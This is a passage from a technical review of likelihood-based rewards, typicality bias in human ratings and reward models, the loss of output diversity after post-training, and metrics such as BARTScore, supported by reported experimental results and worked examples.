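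In a separate set of runs with four attempts per question, JEPO was about as accurate as plain log-probability with greedy search. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO wasn't worth the extra complexity.

### On long answers, the reasoning disappeared

For the long answers, the only measure was how well the models predicted the reference. The table shows this as perplexity, with the average reasoning length in tokens in brackets. That length includes a few formatting tokens, and the five tokens in the last row are all formatting.

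| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
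| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as we would expect from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning to two decimal places, but only because the models had almost stopped reasoning, which made the two methods nearly the same.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. This slightly overstates their results, since average token probability did nearly as well on long answers and better on short ones with sampling. Nobody judged the proofs or the Alpaca responses, so these results don't show whether the writing improved.

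They traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models, in which shorter reasoning for a given question tended to make the reference answer more probable. The reward therefore favoured shorter reasoning. On the short-answer datasets the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered, but on long answers it never recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. First training the models to reason before answering kept the reasoning at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched supervised fine-tuning.

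Much longer training may help. Tang and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters eventually predicted held-out proofs better when trained with JEPO than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained for about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with larger batches. But they too measured only likelihood, because even the best models of the time were poor at grading proofs.

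*NOVER* offers some evidence that doesn't rely on likelihood. On seven tasks, including story writing, translation and questions about emotions, a Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 47.3% after NOVER training and 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning. A model judge graded the open-ended answers. Supervised fine-tuning scored higher, 29.7% to 23.4%, on questions with false premises, such as what a character thought of a conversation they had missed. NOVER can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and the original model rarely declined to answer.

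### Only one wording counts

The reference is usually one of many acceptable answers, and the others get no credit. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one attempt that works in decimals, the model has a 90% chance of answering "1.6" and an 8% chance of answering "8/5". After another attempt that contains a doubtful step, it has a 50% chance of answering "8/5" and a 50% chance of being wrong. The first attempt leads to a correct answer 98% of the time, but its probability reward is 0.08, compared with 0.5 for the second.

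Scoring a known good answer still favours one wording among many with the same meaning, the one the dataset's author chose. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, accuracy improved only slightly. But mathematical answers have few forms, and a model can learn which one a dataset uses. A prose explanation can be worded in far more ways, so this result is weak evidence about long answers.

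Tang and colleagues point out that the exact remedy is to add up the probabilities of every equivalent answer, which is usually impractical because someone would have to list them all. A good checker avoids the need for a list by accepting any correct form. They therefore combined a checker with JEPO on a mathematics dataset in which a program couldn't check at least 40% of the answers. They used ordinary rewards if any of the model's attempts passed the checker, and JEPO otherwise. The combination did about as well as the better of the two methods on each measure.

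*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the model answer first, then measures how probable the reference answer is given that response. If the model has written "1.6", it should assign a high probability to "8/5", so a correct answer written in a different form can earn partial credit. This works only if the model's probabilities reflect that equivalence.

### Predictable words can outweigh the facts

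Most tokens in a long answer are grammar and ordinary phrasing. Suppose a reference answer has 18 such tokens and two that state the key fact, and a model makes two attempts at reasoning. One attempt finds the fact, while the other only imitates the reference's style.

| Reasoning | Each ordinary token | Each key token | Average probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fact | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.845 | −3.4 |
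| Imitates the style | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.860 | −6.9 |

Average probability favours the attempt that missed the fact. Log-probability gets this case right because it heavily penalizes very improbable tokens. But if the token probabilities stay the same and there are more than 50 ordinary tokens, log-probability also favours imitating the style.

One remedy would be to give the key tokens of the reference more weight. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) does something related, but weights the tokens of the reasoning instead. It shows the model the reference answer and measures how much more probable each reasoning token becomes than it was under the original model without the answer, then gives more credit to tokens with larger increases. It also limits the weights so that they can't turn a reward into a penalty. Without such controls, training could become unstable.

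On seven mathematics and science tests, this raised average accuracy from 31.5% with a plain log-probability reward to 34.0%. More than half of the gain came from AMC23, where the model solved four more problems out of 40. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average rose only from 36.4% to 37.0%. A reward for correct answers averaged 34.6% on those four tests, below plain log-probability, but the two were level on mathematics and science.

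### Predicting a novel's next chapter

Fiction has no correct answer at all, but a published book does supply a good one. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used 30 books published in or after 2024, with 1,004 chapters for training. A model received a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model measured how much the plan helped to predict the chapter that the author had really written:

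improvement = 100 × [1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it].

A plan that improved perplexity by 2%, for example from 20 to 19.6, received the full reward of 1. Improvements below 0.05% received 0, and those in between received 0.5 or 0.9. A 2% improvement was hard to reach at first. Before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average.

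After training, the frozen model wrote new chapters from the plans. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred these chapters to ones from untrained and supervised models on almost every measure, especially in science fiction and fantasy. This is better evidence than lower perplexity, because people judged the writing itself. The design also avoids two earlier problems. The scoring model never changes, so it can't learn to assign the real chapter a high likelihood regardless of the plan. The reward also never directly favours likely prose, because the model being trained writes only plans.

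A plan can still receive a reward without containing anything specific to the chapter. A remark such as "the chapter is interesting" might make almost any chapter slightly more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore also scores each plan on a random chapter from another book, and lowers the reward if the plan makes that chapter more likely too.

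## Do human preference labels and reward models also favour likely text?

Human raters tend to prefer the more likely of two responses even when both are equally correct. Reward models learn from such ratings and also inherit preferences from the language models they start from. Likelihood can therefore affect a reward that developers intend as a measure of quality.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

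In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the raters' tendency typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology. People come to like things through repeated exposure, for example, and they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. The paper models the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the response's real merit, π_ref is a base model and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the likelier of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

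To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took the 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and measured how well the difference in per-token log-likelihood predicted which response was rated more helpful. They also ran the test on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

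| Base model | Pairs | α | Likelier response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 59% |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 64% |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 65% |

The last column shows the chance, calculated from the paper's odds ratios, that a response is rated higher than an equally correct one if its likelihood is one standard deviation higher. The percentages are higher for the full set, despite its lower α, because the responses in each pair differ about twice as much in likelihood.

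The effect is clear but modest. Even with a gap of one standard deviation, the less likely response wins about four times in ten.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker evidence. Five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%. Only two of the four datasets had purely human labels. The test also didn't adjust for correctness, so some of the agreement may be because better responses are more likely.

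### How a small bias could sharpen a model

Training with the usual KL penalty has the optimum π_ref × exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Substituting the reward above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp{[r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)]/β}

= π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp[r_true(x, y)/β].

The noise term drops out because it is the same for every response to a prompt. For equally good responses, the last factor is also constant, which leaves the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If many jokes about coffee are equally good, a slight preference for familiar jokes determines which ones the model tells.

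The measured values of α come from fits to per-token log-likelihoods, but the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, so they can't go directly into this formula. If the reward depends on the per-token log-likelihood, the exponent among responses of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT).

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the original formula gives an exponent of 12.4, which would remove nearly all variety. The per-token version gives 1.57 for a 20-token joke and 1.06 for a 200-token answer. Lowering β to 0.001 raises the per-token exponent for the 200-token answer to 3.9. All these figures assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly.

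The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much variety the effect removes. *Verbalized Sampling* describes typicality bias as a central cause of collapse towards a few stock responses. That may be true when β is small, but GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a small β can cause collapse even when the reward has no typicality term.

### Is it a bias or a real merit?

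The HelpSteer test treats correctness as the only merit, but a helpful answer also has to be clear, complete and relevant. A response with garbled grammar is less likely and less helpful, so a rater who marks it down isn't showing a bias. Two responses with the same correctness rating may still differ in correctness, because the rating scale has only a few steps.

Length could contribute too. Long passages tend to become more predictable as they go on, which raises their per-token likelihood. If raters also prefer longer answers, α will partly reflect that preference. A cleaner test would have people compare paraphrases of the same length and clarity that differ only in how familiar the wording is.

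Expert reviewers of scientific papers show a slight preference for less likely text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* reports that high-perplexity papers received more of the highest ratings and, with three of the four scoring models, fewer of the lowest. Reviewers look for new ideas, whereas HelpSteer's raters judged helpfulness, so there is no reason to expect the same α for both.

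Rewarding familiar wording can cause problems even if it is a real merit. The formula gives the same extra reward for each equal increase in log-likelihood, however likely the text already is. In open-ended writing, people's ratings rise with likelihood only up to a point. A reward model that learned a linear relationship would keep giving higher rewards to more predictable text after readers had started to find it dull.

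### What reward models inherit from their base models

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so the base model's probabilities can influence the reward scores even if the preference labels favour neither likely nor unlikely text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts. Half were questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst thing.

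The researchers compared the rankings of two groups of words from a list that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

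The same difference was present before any reward training. In answers about the best thing, both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, while both versions of Gemma 2 2B gave them to communion words.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from those two instruction-tuned models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. Even then, a reward model built on a third model family, Qwen, differed from the other two.

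Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

These results show that reward scores reflect differences between base models, but they don't show that reward models simply give high scores to likely words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, reports that Gemma base models gave high probabilities to "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" as answers to a question about the greatest thing, but none of these ranked near the top for the reward models.

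The base models' probabilities resembled the reward scores more closely when the researchers took each word's log-probability as an answer for "the best thing" and subtracted its log-probability as an answer for "the worst thing". The resemblance improved mainly for newer and larger models. The subtraction removes much of the effect of how common a word is, leaving a measure of how well the word fits the question.

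### Do reward models favour a particular model's style?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied full responses rather than single words. They used 2,400 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and calculated the log-likelihood per byte of all 4,800 responses under ten language models. From each model's value they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values. A response therefore scores zero if it is equally likely under all the models, and above zero for a model whose style it particularly suits.

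They then correlated these style scores with the rewards from five reward models. For each reward model, the table shows the correlation for its own base model, the highest correlation, and the mean absolute value of all ten correlations.

| Reward model | Own base | Highest | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
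| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | Not tested | 0.18 | 0.10 |

For all five reward models, the highest correlation was with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and none of them is built on it. So the correlation can't be mainly inherited from their base models. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to recognise the styles of the models that wrote or labelled their training data.

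The style score may also partly measure quality. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicts good answers better than the older comparison models do, good answers will get a high style score for Qwen. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which kinds of question receive high rewards. An average correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, though the highest correlation accounts for 14%.

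This method removes whatever makes a response likely under all the models, so it can't show whether reward models favour likely text in general. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports some evidence across languages that they don't. In 14 of 16 combinations of reward model and task, languages whose text was less likely on average got higher rewards, and the mean correlation was 0.38. But the study used total log-likelihood, which also falls when a model needs more tokens to write the same sentence, so length may explain part of the result.

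In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested inheritance more directly. They had reward models score responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts, then converted the scores to ranks because reward scales differ. Reward models built on the same base model tended to rank responses from that model or its relatives slightly higher than reward models built on other bases did. The effect was statistically significant and persisted among reward models trained on the same data. Differences in response quality can't explain it, because all the reward models ranked the same responses.

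The match between the reward model and the model being trained also mattered. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an assistant that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. With competent reward models from its own family, trained on similar prompts, it reached 59.5 to 60.7. With three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, although those three were more accurate on the benchmark. Fein and colleagues suggest that a preference for familiar styles may partly explain this, but neither study isolated that cause.

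Small preferences of this kind matter most when several responses are equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give substantially different scores to responses that people consider comparably good. Training then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring responses, even though people don't consider them clearly better.

### Why reward can still fall as likelihood rises

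The trade-off that Tan and colleagues prove seems to contradict all this. In large batches of text from a model trained on preferences, a higher average reward goes with a lower average likelihood under the reference model:

average log π_ref + (average r)/β ≈ constant.

Their argument does not depend on how the reward scores likely text, so it also holds for a reward with typicality bias. If a batch's average log-likelihood is higher by 1, its average reward must be lower by β. Its average real merit must then be lower by α + β, because typicality bias adds α to the reward without adding merit.

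The following invented example has β = 1 and four kinds of response, which the trained model writes equally often.

| Kind | Log-likelihood under reference model | Reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 4 | −6 |
| B | −12 | 6 | −6 |
| C | −20 | 1 | −19 |
| D | −22 | 3 | −19 |

Across single responses, likelier text tends to get a higher reward, with a correlation of 0.71. But if one batch contains equal numbers of A and C, and another equal numbers of B and D, the first has an average log-likelihood of −15 and an average reward of 2.5, while the second has −17 and 4.5. The likelier batch therefore has the lower reward. A reversal like this, caused by grouping the data, is called Simpson's paradox.

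The reversal appears only if something other than chance changes the mix of responses from one batch to another, because the averages of random batches have the same correlation as single responses.

Tan and colleagues used 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature to generate responses from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on preferences for helpfulness. For each combination, they generated 2,000 responses and resampled them into many large batches. The rank correlation between likelihood and reward was 0.38 across single responses but −0.93 across batch averages. Higher temperatures produced batches with lower average likelihood and higher average reward.

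The correlations may partly reflect other differences between the responses. Total log-likelihood falls as responses get longer, so if higher temperatures produced longer answers and the reward model favoured length, the negative correlation would look stronger. The positive correlation pools answers to 1,000 prompts, and some prompts may have answers that are both likelier and better than those to other prompts.

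A negative correlation across sampling settings therefore doesn't show that a reward model penalises likely text. To test that, researchers need to compare responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in likelihood.

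## How much diversity is lost, and can it be restored?

Post-training can remove most of the variety in a model's answers to a prompt. In one well-documented case, about two-thirds of the variation in meaning disappeared, though some of that variation was among wrong answers. Prompting and further training can restore some of the lost variety.

### Why one answer isn't enough

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. A single answer would look random, so researchers have to compare many responses to the same prompt to measure diversity.

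Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time picks a river in 80% of its responses, a thief in 10% and a weaver in 10%. The chance that two responses use the same idea, called the collision probability, is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.66. Its reciprocal gives an effective number of 1.5 ideas. The exponential of the entropy, used earlier for the four-response example, gives rare ideas more weight and comes to 1.9.

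Both figures require somebody to decide which responses share an idea. Researchers often avoid this by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the similarity over all pairs of responses, where a pair of identical texts scores 1.

Counting different words is a poor way to measure how much a model's responses differ in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that when developers trained a model to reason, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

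### Where training reduces diversity

Karouzos and colleagues followed the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through three training routes. They drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, removed any reasoning text, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
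|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think's supervised data were 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the diversity that model had lost. Switching off Think's reasoning did not restore its diversity, so the loss was in the weights rather than caused by reasoning before answering.

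RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied responses, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the diversity loss remained, so the rest came from removing errors. The figure was 83% for following explicit instructions, but 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another.

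Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't break down their loss of diversity. Think and Instruct each lost about 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one story is better off with either trained model, but if many people each ask for one, their stories will be much more alike than the base model's would be.

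### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that switching models adds little diversity. Each of 25 models wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

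The 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts is a low baseline for those similarities. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two responses to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all same-prompt pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

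Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, and 90% of the metaphors used a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

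### The same few names

Names allow a better comparison with people, because civil registers record which ones parents choose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When the models had no special instructions about names, a model's most common name, often Elara or Elias, went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register. Novelists choose names differently from parents, but that is unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold gap.

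Across stories, two characters from the same model had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. The problem appears only when stories are compared, because naming a character Elara is not a flaw in any single story.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the top name's share to 8%, but mostly promoted the next most likely names, and one Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. The ban also led models to invent more names. In English, the share of characters with names found in the register fell from 52% to 20%.

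### Some models are too varied

Not all models have low diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with people. It divided each model's collision probability by the human one, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much variety.

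On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1. On programming problems, measured by similarity in program structure, the two Gemma models' programs were less varied than those written by humans, while the two Qwen models' programs were more varied.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With about 3,000 or more survey examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. The model that started closest to human diversity rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it fell back towards 1.

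Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

|human collision probability − model collision probability| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model).

If the KL divergence is 0.01, for instance, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers reduces this divergence, so a close enough fit also produces the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without fitting closely. One that splits 70% to 30% between two answers has the same collision probability as a population that splits 30% to 70%, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the model gives each opinion as often as people do.

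### Rewards or training data?

Most of the diversity loss in Think happened before preference training began, so typicality bias in preference labels can't have directly caused it. The bias may have contributed indirectly if preference training had already narrowed the two teachers' writing. In Instruct, preference training accounted for 23 of the 66 points lost. A reward that favours likely text could therefore directly explain at most about a third of the total loss, and probably less, since preference training may also have reduced diversity by removing bad answers. The balance differs between models and tasks. Karouzos and colleagues note that Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that diversity in story generation fell most steeply at the preference stage.

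The evidence against narrow supervised data is more direct. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that story diversity fell as they added fine-tuning examples, and that models that fitted those examples better were less diverse. Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but after instruction tuning, the larger models' stories were usually less varied. On names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

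This is compatible with the finding that supervised fine-tuning restores diversity, because the two cases use the same method on different data. A model fine-tuned on thousands of people's answers learns a wider range of answers than one fine-tuned on the answers of two models.

Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, may add to the loss. Yun and colleagues attributed reduced diversity to templates in a 2025 study. Karouzos and colleagues cite that study, but their own experiment did not isolate the effect, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from templates.

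### Asking for several answers

Raising the temperature or sampling from more of the next-token distribution has limited success in restoring diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to how the 14 models they studied ranked tokens. Suitable and unsuitable tokens were mixed together, so a looser cutoff admitted errors along with good alternatives, and a strict one excluded both. Small losses also multiply. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the good responses remain possible.

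Rewording the prompt changes some measures of diversity more than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several responses at once, each with a probability, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The model writes these probabilities as part of its reply, and they are not the likelihoods it assigns to the jokes. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, they report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity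 as asking for one response at a time and recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

In verbalized sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) compares the method with asking a model to list every answer it can. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows it as a percentage, for 50 answers per question.

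| Questions | Model | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | Llama 8B | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Fixed set of answers | GPT-4o | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Open-ended | Llama 8B | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Open-ended | GPT-4o | 11.0 | 8.7 |

The original version of verbalized sampling puts the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. It scored below the plain list in all four cases, but the plain list also scored lower when it was requested in the system prompt. With both requests in the system prompt, adding probabilities raised Llama's score on the fixed-answer questions from 72.0% to 79.2% and made little difference in the other cases. These results are consistent with the gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times, which is relative to asking for single responses.

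Asking for a list of answers lowers their average quality. For a randomly chosen model in the same study, 50 separate requests for one answer produced about 14 distinct answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for lists produced about 28 distinct answers, but the average quality fell to 3.7, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. A reward model scored the answers to open-ended questions, so some of the drop could reflect a bias toward familiar answers in the reward model.

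Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted verbalized sampling to names. The model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program rejects any set containing a name that accounts for at least 2% of characters, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, and picks the remaining set with the highest stated probability. This cut the chance of two characters sharing a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Choosing among the sets without rejecting any reduced that chance by 89%. The experiment did not test lists of names without probabilities, so it can't show whether the probabilities helped.

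### Training for variety

Springer and colleagues tried to keep a base model's range of subjects while teaching it to follow instructions. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic, type and main entities before the text. During fine-tuning, the model saw similar descriptions before the responses, but the training loss excluded them, so the model learned how to answer without learning to favour the fine-tuning data's subjects. Given a new prompt, the model first writes a description and then a response that matches it.

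In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinarily fine-tuned model and its base model. In the best test result, diversity fell by a sixth of the usual amount. But developers have to add the descriptions during pretraining, so they can't easily apply the method to an existing model.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that works on existing models. The model receives six copies of a prompt, each assigning it a different numbered role. Each response earns a diversity reward based on its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if a reward model rates it above a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. The reward for quality levels off above the threshold, which limits how far small differences between good answers can push the model towards one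 of them.

On four tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way reached an average distance of 0.482 between responses, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, an earlier method that trains on preference pairs chosen for both diversity and quality. Its average accuracy on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points over the original model. The distance measure somewhat favors the trained model, because training directly rewarded a similar measure. More convincingly, the trained model gave 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", while the original gave 18. Without a role number, the trained model goes back to giving a single standard answer, which is what most people want when they ask for a fact.

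## How do automatic metrics built on likelihood misjudge text?

Metrics that score text by a model's token probabilities often rank summaries and translations more accurately than older automatic metrics. But they also inflate the scores of text that resembles the scoring model's own output, and they can give lower scores to better text that a person wrote.

Metrics built on likelihood are appealing partly because many of them don't need a reference, a human-written answer to compare with. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that references are expensive and, for tasks such as dialogue, also hard to create.

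### Scoring a summary by hand

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, grade a text y by how likely the language model BART finds it after reading another text x:

BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where m is the number of tokens in y. This is the per-token log-likelihood. The original formula allows a different weight for each token, but Yuan and colleagues found that equal weights worked best. What the score measures depends on which texts take the places of x and y.

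| Direction | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Source → output | The summary is likely, given the article |
| Reference → output | The summary is likely, given a human-written summary |
| Output → reference | The human-written summary is likely, given the machine's |
| Average of the two reference directions | The two summaries overlap in meaning |

Suppose an article reports that a council will shut a bridge until May, and a system writes the summary "Bridge shut until May". With invented probabilities, the source → output score works out like this:

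| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| shut | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| until | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| May | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Average | | −0.92 |

If "closed" replaces "shut" and BART gives it a probability of 0.50, the summary "Bridge closed until May" scores −0.69. The meaning is the same, but "closed" is the more familiar wording.

A wrong summary can also score higher than a correct one. Suppose BART gives "further" a probability of 0.30 after "until", half what it gives "May", and then gives "notice" 0.98. "Bridge shut until further notice" scores −0.88, slightly better than the correct summary, because its average includes "notice", which was almost certain after "further".

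The output → reference direction is better at catching omissions. If the summary were only "Bridge shut", BART would assign a low probability to "May" in the human-written version, which would lower the score.

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same formula but adds an instruction, such as a request for a "fluent and grammatical summary". Changing the instruction is meant to change which quality the likelihood measures. *T5Score* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaces BART with a multilingual model, mT5, and can also learn from human ratings.

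### How well the scores matched people's ratings

When Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore on translation, summarisation and the description of structured data, it beat the leading metrics of the time in 16 of 22 comparisons. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference, and BERTScore compares the two texts' embeddings.

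| Metric | Coherence | Factuality | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BARTScore | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

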